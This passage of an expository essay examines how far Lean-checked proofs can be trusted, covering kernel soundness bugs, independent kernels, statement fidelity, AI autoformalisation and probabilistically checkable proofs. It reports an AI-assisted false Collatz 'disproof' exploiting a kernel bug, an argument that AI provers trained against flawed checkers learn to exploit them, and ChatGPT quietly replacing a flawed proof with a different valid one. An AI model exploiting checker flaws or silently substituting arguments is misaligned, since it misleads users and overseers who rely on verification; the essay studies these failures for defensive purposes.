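3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
4. It runs the exported proof through the kernel and, if the user wishes, through a second kernel by other developers.

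A proof that passes the check proves the theorem in the challenge file, provided that the sandbox is secure and the kernel, operating system and hardware work correctly. If two kernels must both accept the proof, only one of them needs to be correct.

Checking a proof also requires some trust in the computer's arithmetic. Lean normally relies on GMP, a widely used library, for calculations with very large numbers. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the notes to a September release, says that Lean now requires a recent version of GMP because bugs in older ones could produce unsound results in rare cases. A memory fault could in principle change a verdict too, and running the check again on another machine is an easy way to guard against that.

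### False proofs that passed

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Computers have tested vast numbers of cases without finding an exception. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that an AI system had helped to produce. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

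The kernel was wrong because it lacked a check in its handling of one kind of type definition, as Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (1 August 2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Comparator offered no protection by itself because it relied on the same kernel, as Lean FRO acknowledges in the release notice, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

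People found more flaws when they used AI to look for them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a model specialised in cybersecurity to find further programming mistakes in the kernel, which the developers had fixed by the time of de Moura's post. Selsam then reported three more ways to prove a falsehood, two through the kernel and one through the software that manages its memory, and Lean 4.34.0 fixed them in September. Earlier in 2026, Claude had also helped find seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq.

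All the Lean flaws required deliberately constructed input, and ordinary Lean source code could not reach them, so they give little reason to doubt a theorem that a mathematician formalised in good faith. AI provers are a harder case because they can cheat without being told to. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI agents trained against a flawed proof checker will learn to exploit its flaws, as they have with other flawed tests. Intent is hard to establish even in the Collatz case. The "disproof" also got past a second checker through a bug that had become public shortly before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

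### What a second checker adds

Because Lean stores proofs as objects, other programs can recheck them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean itself that can verify all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The Lean FRO (2026) argued in a June presentation that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

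Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, was unconvinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after the Collatz fix, he notes that nanoda had also accepted the false proof. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

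The record since then is more favourable to second checkers. The table draws on de Moura's post and the notes to Lean 4.34.0.

| Flaw in Lean's kernel or runtime | What nanoda did |
|---|---|
| Missing check behind the Collatz "disproof" | A week-old version accepted the proof, through an unrelated bug that newer versions no longer had |
| Further kernel mistakes that OpenAI's model found by 1 August | Caught all of them |
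| Kernel flaw in reusing the results of earlier checks | Caught both false proofs built on it |
| Kernel flaw in recognising which terms are statements | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory-management flaw | Not affected, because it does not use Lean's runtime |

Nanoda would have rejected most of these false proofs. The evidence comes from deliberate tests in which the investigators already knew the proofs were false, so Paulson could still say that no independent checker had caught a false proof that a user believed was correct. But the tests show whether such a proof would have got through, which is the more important question.

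The two failures differ in kind. In one, the official kernel and nanoda both accepted a false proof because of a single reported flaw. Two programmers working separately can overlook the same thing, and copying code makes a shared flaw more likely. Carneiro's checker had the Collatz bug because that part of its code followed the official kernel. According to the release notes, Carneiro's checker probably did not have the flaw that nanoda missed in September, so a third program would have helped in that case.

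The Collatz case is more troubling, because the two programs had different bugs and still accepted the same proof. A second checker that misses different errors is good protection against accidents, since one proof is unlikely to hit both bugs by chance. But a prover who knows a bug in each kernel can try to write a single proof that exploits both. The second kernel still makes this harder, because the prover must learn of both bugs before either is fixed and find a way to combine them. Users with an up-to-date nanoda were already safe when the Collatz "disproof" appeared.

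Paulson also proposes putting less into the kernel. In Robin Milner's design, which Isabelle and HOL Light follow, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create, so proofs don't need to be stored. These systems also build recursive types and functions outside the kernel, from a few basic principles. Lean has recursive types in its kernel, and that is where the Collatz bug was. De Moura argues that a malicious prover can tamper with files or memory, so the kernel should be able to check a proof in its own process, which stored proofs make possible. He was replying to a different suggestion, that Lean should restrict which programs can send definitions to the kernel, but his argument is also relevant to Milner's design. It is a strong reason to store proofs when the work comes from an untrusted AI. A system could have both stored proofs and a smaller kernel,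 and one of Lean's contributors is now developing simpler kernels.

A more ambitious remedy is to prove that the kernel is correct. Lean 4.35.0 comes with four additional kernels, which a user can run alongside the official one with a single command. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, has a proof of consistency. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless the set theory contains one. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. Con-leche checks Mathlib in 100 seconds. A bug in the official kernel alone therefore cannot have left a false theorem in the version of Mathlib that con-leche checked.

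This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. But the circularity would cause harm only if the official kernel had accepted a false consistency proof and con-leche also contained a real error that a false theorem could exploit. The compiler and runtime are a more practical worry, since faulty compilation can make a correct program misbehave. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug could now get a false proof past both kernels only if it affected both languages in the same way.

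Running several kernels also multiplies the computation needed for checking, and the proofs are growing quickly. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects this large. The Lean FRO is working on more compact proof files and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

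## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

Even when every available kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes only its formal statement. The user also needs that statement to have *fidelity*, meaning that it matches what people meant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim in the author's own words, the artefact that a tool checks, and the tool's verdict. An error can enter between the claim and the artefact, or between the artefact and the verdict. Apart from the occasional bug, a kernel prevents the second kind of error, but it can't detect the first because it never receives the author's words.

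Xena illustrates the first gap with a plausible attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which amounts to this line of Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts the line as a well-formed statement. To state Fermat's theorem, the author has to add that a, b and c are not zero.

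### Mistakes that a proof exposes, and mistakes that it hides

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would eventually discover this mistake, because a false statement has no proof. The mistake could do more damage if the user asked an AI system to either prove or disprove the statement. The system could return a valid disproof, with 0 for all three bases and 3 for the exponent, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

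Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are worse, because the proof then succeeds. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds whenever a and b are at least 0. If an AI system writes "at least 1" instead, the statement is still true and Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers a = ½. If the system requires only that a + b is at least 0, the theorem also covers a = 10 and b = −1, where it holds only because Lean defines the square root of every negative number as 0. Functions in Lean need a value for every input, so Lean's libraries assign undefined cases conventional values that a mathematician reading "√" would not expect.

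In the extreme case, a theorem's conditions are so strict that almost nothing meets them. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces an example through the history of a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem concerns a sequence of random amounts, which can be thought of as a gambler's winnings in successive rounds. It assumes that the expected winnings in each round are zero, given everything known before the round. Because an index was off by one, an early version also required the winnings to be known before the round. An amount that is already known and has an expected value of zero must be zero, so that version applied only to games in which the gambler never won or lost anything. No kernel could have detected this error, because a theorem about such games can have a valid proof.

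A completed proof is therefore strong evidence that the formal statement is true, but not that it is as strong as the author intended.

### Counting the October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics written by an AI model. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 problem families. The share with Lean code depends on what is counted. Xena says about 45% of the 722 papers have it. Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts, because OpenAI withdrew three, and cite the repository's figure of about 42% of "top-line results". Xena also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, but 45% of the papers would be about 325, so the two Xena figures evidently count different things.

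For about 38 of those 290 theorems, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, in full generality. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Xena calls the corollary an impressive result in its own right. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that a computer has checked the result in its title. Xena suspects that OpenAI published the collection when some of the formalisations were unfinished.

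The other 252 theorems may also differ from their papers in detail. Qiu and colleagues found that one paper requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on the version's scope. Omitting a condition makes a theorem stronger if it is about every object of some kind, but weaker if it asserts that such an object exists, because the proof may then supply an object without the missing property. Xena sees no reason to expect the remaining formalisations to fail, but points out that for many of the papers nobody has done the checks.

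OpenAI withdrew the three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is what one would expect if formalisation works, because Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign. But three withdrawals among some 400 papers without code are too few for a comparison with the papers that have it. A paper with Lean code could also contain a sign error, even if the code proves exactly the theorem in the paper.

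### A proved theorem beside an unchecked argument

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how this happens with a school-level example. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and argues that neither factor is negative. The factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0 while p(0) = 1, and so is the claim about the factors, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. That proof establishes the theorem, but a user who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would wrongly believe that their original proof was correct.

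This is a natural result of *autoformalisation*, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. The system usually revises its Lean code until Lean's kernel accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation can never pass, so the procedure rewards the system for finding a different proof. Eigner and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of fidelity. A formalisation is *statement-faithful* if it establishes the author's claim, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning.

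Bastounis and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in a major result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. The company published a paper with Lean code. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function F on a two-dimensional torus and an operator N that takes its derivative in a fixed direction. It bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the function obtained by undoing N, in terms of the derivatives of F. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5.

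The number of derivatives comes from a short calculation. The proof splits F into waves, each with a frequency k.

1. If the first s derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most about |k|⁻ˢ.
2. Undoing N can multiply that wave by about |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of the result can multiply it by about |k|ᵐ.
4. With s = m + 4, the three factors together give |k|⁻³.
5. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r. The total is therefore comparable to the sum of 1/r², which is finite.

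The Lean proof arranges the estimate differently and gets |k|⁻⁴, which requires one more derivative. The calculation supports the paper's figure, so the mismatch doesn't point to an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper is correct. But the Lean code does not prove the lemma as the paper states it. They found a larger difference in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. There the Lean proof uses a different method and reaches a bound with an extra quantity, which can't simply be converted into the paper's bound.

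The mismatches inside the paper do not weaken the final theorem about blow-up, which the kernel has verified. But a lemma that appears only in the paper, or in a stronger form there, is as reliable as any other unrefereed lemma, so anyone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another proof should check it first.

The same thing happened openly in December 2026, when OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the accompanying Lean theorem is the negation of the conjecture, proved by showing that one such space is not smoothly equivalent to the sphere. The conjecture is therefore false, but the Lean proof follows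 a different route from the lead paper and does not cover the papers' further claims, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples. Morrison (2026), whose earlier research underlies the lead paper's method, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the lead paper's argument might be nonsense because it had no Lean proof yet, and invited others to help write one.

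### "Harder than the halting problem"

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a perfectly faithful translator would have to solve a problem harder than the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve in every case. The halting problem is to determine, for any given program, whether it eventually stops. Their example, slightly simplified, is the following textbook passage.

1. Take a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ.
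2. Let m be the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ.
3. Let r = 1/(m + 1).
4. Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last line holds for any number r, but m may not exist. Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. Every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n qualifies, m does not exist and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator must then decline to translate the passage. An ordinary translation into Lean still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Then m is 0, r is 1 and the last line becomes 4 = 4.

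To be right every time, the translator must be able to tell whether m exists. Suppose it had a device that could determine whether any given program stops. For each n, the translator could use the device on a program that tries every combination of x₁, …, xₖ and stops when it finds a solution. If the program never stops, that n qualifies. The translator could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found one that qualified, but if none did, it would search forever without finding that out. The theorem shows that when k is at least 9, no method succeeds in every case, even with the device. Adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of m makes the problem harder still, without limit.

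A translator that always answered correctly, with either a faithful translation or a refusal, would have to solve problems at every one of these levels. The paper summarises this by calling faithful autoformalisation harder than any computational problem. A real translator does not have to meet that standard. It can report that it could not determine whether m exists, ask the author, or make the existence of m an explicit assumption, which readers of the formal statement will see and the author then has to justify.

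The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from solving particular cases, such as p = x₁ + x₂ − n, which took one line. Similarly, no algorithm can determine for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but mathematicians prove theorems every day. The paper's examples, which show that current systems do mistranslate, matter more in practice than the theorem.

The theorem is weak support for the view of Eigner and colleagues that a human has to decide questions of fidelity, since people have no known method for the hard cases either. Their better argument is that some sentences have no definite meaning until their author chooses one. For example, if a paper gives the largest value of some quantity as 0.37, only the author knows whether that is exact or rounded.

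### How much there is to read

An optimistic reply is that the first gap is small enough for people to close by reading. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, because a theorem's statement is short even when its proof is very long. Fermat's Last Theorem is the ideal case, with a one-line statement and a proof of about 13 million lines. The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is nearly as good. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no accompanying paper, so nobody had to compare the code with a written argument. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines a reader must examine,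 including the statements of four related theorems.

A short statement may use words with long definitions, and the reader needs those definitions too. According to Mickus and Petkevičius, a person has to read the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, down to a library the reader already trusts. Lemmas that the kernel has accepted need no reading, however odd they look, because a true lemma cannot lead to a false conclusion. Skipping them can shorten the work a great deal. Qiu and colleagues cite a tool that picked out 14 items for a person to check from the 227 on which a theorem about Brownian motion depends.

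For some theorems, the part left to check is thousands of lines long. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification asserts that a certain list of them is complete. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in 2026. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. These include definitions of all the sporadic groups, the exceptional ones that belong to no infinite family. Most of the sporadic groups are still missing from Mathlib. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, even though nobody has begun a proof.

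At the recommended 200 lines an hour, reading 5,600 lines would take 28 hours and reading 10,000 would take 50. That is very little time for a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of journal pages, so Miranda's reply holds as far as reading time is concerned. But the reader has to know both Lean and the theory of sporadic groups, and has to notice when a definition leaves out a condition even though its name suggests it is correct. Reading is also the kind of unreliable check that kernels were meant to replace. When Xena discussed the classification in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

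According to Xena, the best evidence for those definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group. If the definition of a sporadic group accidentally described some other group, the list would lack an entry, so the claim that it is complete would be false and have no proof. But the proof is no evidence against a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

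### Libraries, test lemmas and experts

The simplest way to reduce the reading is to state theorems in terms that other people have already checked. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors, according to Hales, and a wrong definition there is likely to cause trouble for someone who tries to use it. For example, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis as part of Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

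The case also shows how quickly a community can settle fidelity when the statement is ready. Xena had proposed four questions to ask about any Lean repository, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four a day after the release:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version.
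2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it.
3. Does the code prove that statement? The communities wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that the proved theorem was the same.
4. Is the proof valid? Several kernels accepted it.

Only the first question required judgement about meaning. On the third, Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the tools matched all five of the release's main theorems to the separate file. Comparing the text alone would not be enough, because the same words can refer to different definitions. A few days later, another researcher released a shorter version of the proof, built on a different version of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found that the main definitions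 were identical but some of the deeper ones differed, and noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

New definitions can also be tested by proving facts about them that people already know. Artificial Wasteland does this for the Riemann Hypothesis by removing one condition at a time. In Mathlib's version, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Without the condition on even numbers, the statement is false, because the zeta function is zero at −2, whose real part is not ½. A Lean proof of this takes a few lines and confirms both that the condition is necessary and that Mathlib's zeta function is zero at −2, as it should be.

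David Loeffler's first version of the statement left out the condition that s is not 1, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the omission. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean it must have one, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977. If this arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal "Riemann Hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since the value is not 0, the condition makes no difference, and a test lemma in Lean now proves this.

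Test lemmas could also catch the kind of mistake that Axiom's proof does not rule out. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, is the only simple group with 7,920 elements. If Lean proofs showed that the library's version of M₁₁ is simple and has 7,920 elements, readers could skip its definition and trust only Mathlib's definitions of "simple" and "number of elements". But such tests detect only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, and few definitions have properties that identify them so completely.

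AI systems can do some of the reading, though not yet reliably. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models on whether 197 statements from 18 Lean projects matched their sources. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, while answering "no match" every time would have scored 56%. The 82.7% is hard to interpret, because another OpenAI model proposed the reference answers and a human decided only the cases it was uncertain about. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a second evaluation, in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as faithful were weaker than their sources. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that did have a faithful formalisation, so it was sound on this test but far from complete.

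Agreement between AI systems is some evidence of fidelity if the systems tend to make different mistakes, so Eigner and colleagues go too far in saying it never is. But their reason, that two systems can misread a claim in the same way, is a reasonable warning about models with similar training. Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean in the spring of 2026 illustrates the risk. It produced a library of about 45,000 declarations, and Meta relied mainly on other AI systems to check that they were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users soon objected. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a user who looked through them could not find an accurate one. Another user found that the results proved from a geometry book were those that Mathlib already contained. The AI reviewers should have caught these failures, though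 the users were commenting on individual books and not auditing all 26.

Human experts remain the most trustworthy judges, and careful projects report expert judgments separately from the results of the kernel's proof checks. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 papers on optimisation into Lean. All the code compiled, and experts then separately reviewed its fidelity to the papers. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a collaborative effort to formalise faster methods of multiplying whole numbers. Five of its ten projects were labelled "Proved", but only three of those proved the general claim, while the other two covered particular numerical cases. In a related session, an AI system added 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none made progress towards the target.

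Expert attention is scarce, however. The Riemann Hypothesis attracted many specialists within a day, and they had only one famous statement to consider. At five minutes each, Meta's 45,000 declarations would take one expert 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

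## Probabilistically checkable proofs: testing a few random places

An expert who cannot read all 45,000 of Meta's declarations can read a random sample. If a tenth of the declarations misstate their source, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad one, because each check misses with probability 0.9 and 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05. The size of the library doesn't affect this chance. In general, if a share s of the places is bad, k random checks all miss with probability (1 − s)ᵏ.

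Sampling works much less well on proofs, because one bad step can ruin a proof. If exactly one step in 10,000 is invalid, a referee who checks 100 random steps finds it 1% of the time, and would have to check 9,500 steps for a 95% chance. Sudan's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (2009) points out that the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2 have a single hidden error of this kind. The usual proof format has this weakness, but some others don't. A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a proof encoded so that reading a few random places exposes a false claim with high probability. The encoding makes s large, so whatever the prover writes in support of a false claim, a fixed share of the possible checks will fail.

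### What the PCP theorem guarantees

Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved the *PCP theorem* in the early 1990s. It covers the class NP, which contains every kind of claim that has reasonably short proofs a computer can check quickly. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length.) Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur’s Proof of the PCP Theorem*, give the exact statement. There is a constant q such that every kind of claim in NP has a verifier that handles a claim of n bits as follows:

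1. It tosses at most c log n coins, where c depends only on the kind of claim, and uses the results to choose at most q bits of the proof to read.
2. If the claim is true, there is a proof that it accepts however the coins fall.
3. If the claim is false, it rejects every purported proof with probability at least ½.

Here a claim counts as true only if it has an ordinary proof within the length limit. The verifier reads the whole claim but only q bits of the proof, however long the proof is. The limit on coin tosses also limits the length of the encoded proof. Twenty tosses have about a million possible outcomes, and the verifier reads q bits for each outcome, so it can use at most about q million bits of proof.

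Radhakrishnan and Sudan cite an estimate of about a million for q in the original proof. Johan Håstad later reduced it to three bits, with a probability of rejecting a false claim as close to ½ as desired. If each check rejects a false claim 49% of the time, repeating it 21 times with new coin flips means reading 63 bits and accepting a false claim less than once in a million times.

### The linearity test

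The simplest error-spreading code replaces a short string of bits with a table of sums. For the string 101, the table lists f(x) = x₁ + x₃ for every three-bit string x, which adds the bits of x in the positions where 101 has a 1. All sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

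Functions of this form are called *linear*. They are exactly those that satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where x + y adds the two strings position by position. The *linearity test* picks x and y at random and checks this equation, which takes three reads of the table. For x = 110 and y = 011, the sum x + y is 101, and the table passes because f(110) = 1, f(011) = 1 and f(101) = 0, and 1 + 1 = 0 in this arithmetic.

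Now suppose the prover changes the last entry, f(111), from 0 to 1. The table then differs from the nearest linear function in one entry out of eight, or 12.5%. The test fails whenever exactly one of x, y and x + y is 111, as with x = 110 and y = 001. This happens for 18 of the 64 possible pairs, or 28%.

In general, if f differs from every linear function on at least a share d of its inputs, each test fails with probability at least d. The proof in Radhakrishnan and Sudan is short. Each linear function gets a score equal to the share of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the share on which f disagrees. Fourier analysis shows that the squares of all the scores add up to 1, and that their cubes add up to the probability that the test passes minus the probability that it fails. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest score times the sum of the squares. Since the squares add up to 1,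 this bound equals the largest score, which is at most 1 − 2d. The test therefore fails with probability at least d.

For a string of 20 bits, the table has 1,048,576 entries. If the table differs from every linear function on at least 10% of its entries, 44 tests, which read 132 entries in total, detect this more than 99% of the time.

A table with only a few wrong entries will probably pass, but the verifier can work around them. To find the correct value at x, it picks a random string r and adds f(x + r) and f(r) instead of reading f(x). If 1% of the entries are wrong, this gives the right value at least 98% of the time.

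The table is useful when the string has to satisfy many equations. Suppose there are 10,000 linear equations and the string violates exactly one. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the equations whose coins land heads, which gives a single linear equation. This equation fails exactly when the sum includes the violated one, which happens half the time. The left side of any linear equation is an entry in the table, and the verifier can recover it with two reads. Checking 100 of the equations separately would find the error 1% of the time, while one check of a random sum finds it almost half the time.

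Linear equations are too weak to express logic, but equations with products are enough. For instance, "z is true exactly when x and y both are" becomes z = xy. The prover therefore supplies a second table, containing sums of products of pairs of bits, and the verifier compares it with the first. If both tables are within 1% of linear and the products are wrong, the comparison finds a mismatch at least 21% of the time. But for a 20-bit string, the second table has 2²¹⁰ entries, so nobody could encode a whole proof this way.

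### Dinur's doubling rounds

In 2005, Irit Dinur found a much simpler proof of the PCP theorem, which uses such tables only on pieces of a fixed size. Her proof first turns the claim into many small constraints. Checking a formal proof is a computation, and any computation can be laid out as a grid with one row per step, where each cell depends on only a few cells in the row above. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) describes how to turn this grid into a logical formula. A further translation turns the formula into a network that has a proper three-colouring exactly if the claim has a proof within the length limit.

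The proof is now a colouring, and each link is a constraint on two nodes. If the claim is false, every colouring violates at least one link, but the best colouring may violate only one. In a network with a million links, checking one random link would then find the error one time in a million.

Dinur's method transforms the network in rounds. If the prover could satisfy every constraint before a round, it still can afterwards. Otherwise, each round at least doubles the smallest share of constraints the prover can violate, until that share reaches a fixed constant. Starting from one in a million, this takes at most 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is more than a million.

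During the rounds, each node carries one of 16 symbols instead of one of three colours, and each link has its own list of permitted pairs. A round has four stages, and the third relies on the network being an *expander*, meaning that every group of up to half the nodes has many links to the rest.

| Stage | What it does | Share violated | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split busy nodes | Replaces each node with one copy per link, and adds links that require the copies to match | Falls by a constant factor | Grows by a constant factor |
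| 2. Connect the network | Adds links that any pair of symbols satisfies, so that the network becomes an expander | Falls by a constant factor | Grows by a constant factor |
| 3. Take walks | Combines the constraints along random walks of about t links | Rises in proportion to t | Grows by a factor that rises steeply with t, and the symbols get much longer |
| 4. Shorten the symbols | Replaces each long symbol with tables of sums and their tests, then returns to 16 symbols | Falls to no less than 1/4,000 of its value | Grows by a factor that rises steeply with the symbols' length |

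The third stage does the amplifying by having each node's new symbol record a claimed value for the old symbol of every node within t links. Each new constraint follows a random walk through the network and requires the claims at its two ends to agree with each other and satisfy the old constraints along the way. A walk of t links is roughly t times as likely to include a violated constraint as a single random link, yet the verifier still reads only two symbols. If the prover recorded conflicting claims, many walks would reveal a disagreement. The expander matters because without it the violated constraints might be concentrated in a poorly connected part of the network, where a few walks would include many of them and most walks would include none.

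The new symbols are long. Even with only three links per node and t = 2, a symbol may have to cover 10 nodes at four bits each. The fourth stage removes this growth and reduces the violated share by at most a factor of 4,000, however long the symbols are. So if t is large enough for the first three stages together to raise the violated share 8,000-fold, the whole round at least doubles it.

The drawback is that the proof becomes much longer. If each round made the network ten times as long, 20 rounds would make it 10²⁰ times as long, and the real factors are far larger. In theory this is acceptable because the growth is still polynomial. Dinur also gave a version whose length is only about n times a power of log n, where n is the length of the ordinary proof. By contrast, Sudan's optimistic estimate for Håstad's three-bit version is n to the power of a million.

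### What must hold before the coins are tossed

A PCP verifier needs an exact claim and an exact rule for what counts as a proof. A mathematical theorem must therefore be stated formally, and if the formal statement mistranslates the intended theorem, the verifier will accept a proof of it as readily as Lean would. The prover also needs a complete formal proof to encode, because the constraints cover every step, including those an informal proof would skip with "clearly".

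The prover must also fix the whole proof before learning which places the verifier will read. A prover who knew the three places in advance could set those bits to pass and fill in the rest at random. A prover who could predict the verifier's random choices could do the same. Letting the prover answer each question as it arrives is also unsafe, because the answers might not fit together into any single proof.

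A prose report does not meet the requirement for an exact claim and rule. If its letters were encoded as a table of sums, the linearity test would confirm only that the table is close to the encoding of some text, so a report with a false sentence would pass as easily as the corrected one. Dinur's rounds would not help either, because they multiply violated constraints, and nobody has written constraints for ordinary prose that a false or unsupported sentence would violate.

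A reader who sees a PCP pass learns nothing about why the claim is true. Radhakrishnan and Sudan give Joe Kilian's example of how far a proof's format can be from its subject. Given the Riemann Hypothesis and a limit of 10,000 pages, a computer can quickly produce whole numbers N, L and U such that N has a divisor between L and U if and only if the hypothesis has a proof within that limit. Such a divisor would be a valid proof, which anyone with a computer could check by division, but it would not help a mathematician understand the zeta function. A rejection is not very informative either. The encoding spreads each error, so the place where a check fails may not correspond to the faulty step.

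### Succinct proofs of computation

Practical systems also spread errors, but they use polynomials and cryptography instead of Dinur's rounds. A *succinct proof* shows that a given program produced a given output on a given input, and it is far shorter than a record of the run. The prover first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of all the intermediate values. This fixes the values, because finding different ones with the same fingerprint would require breaking the cryptography. The prover learns the random choices only after publishing the commitment.

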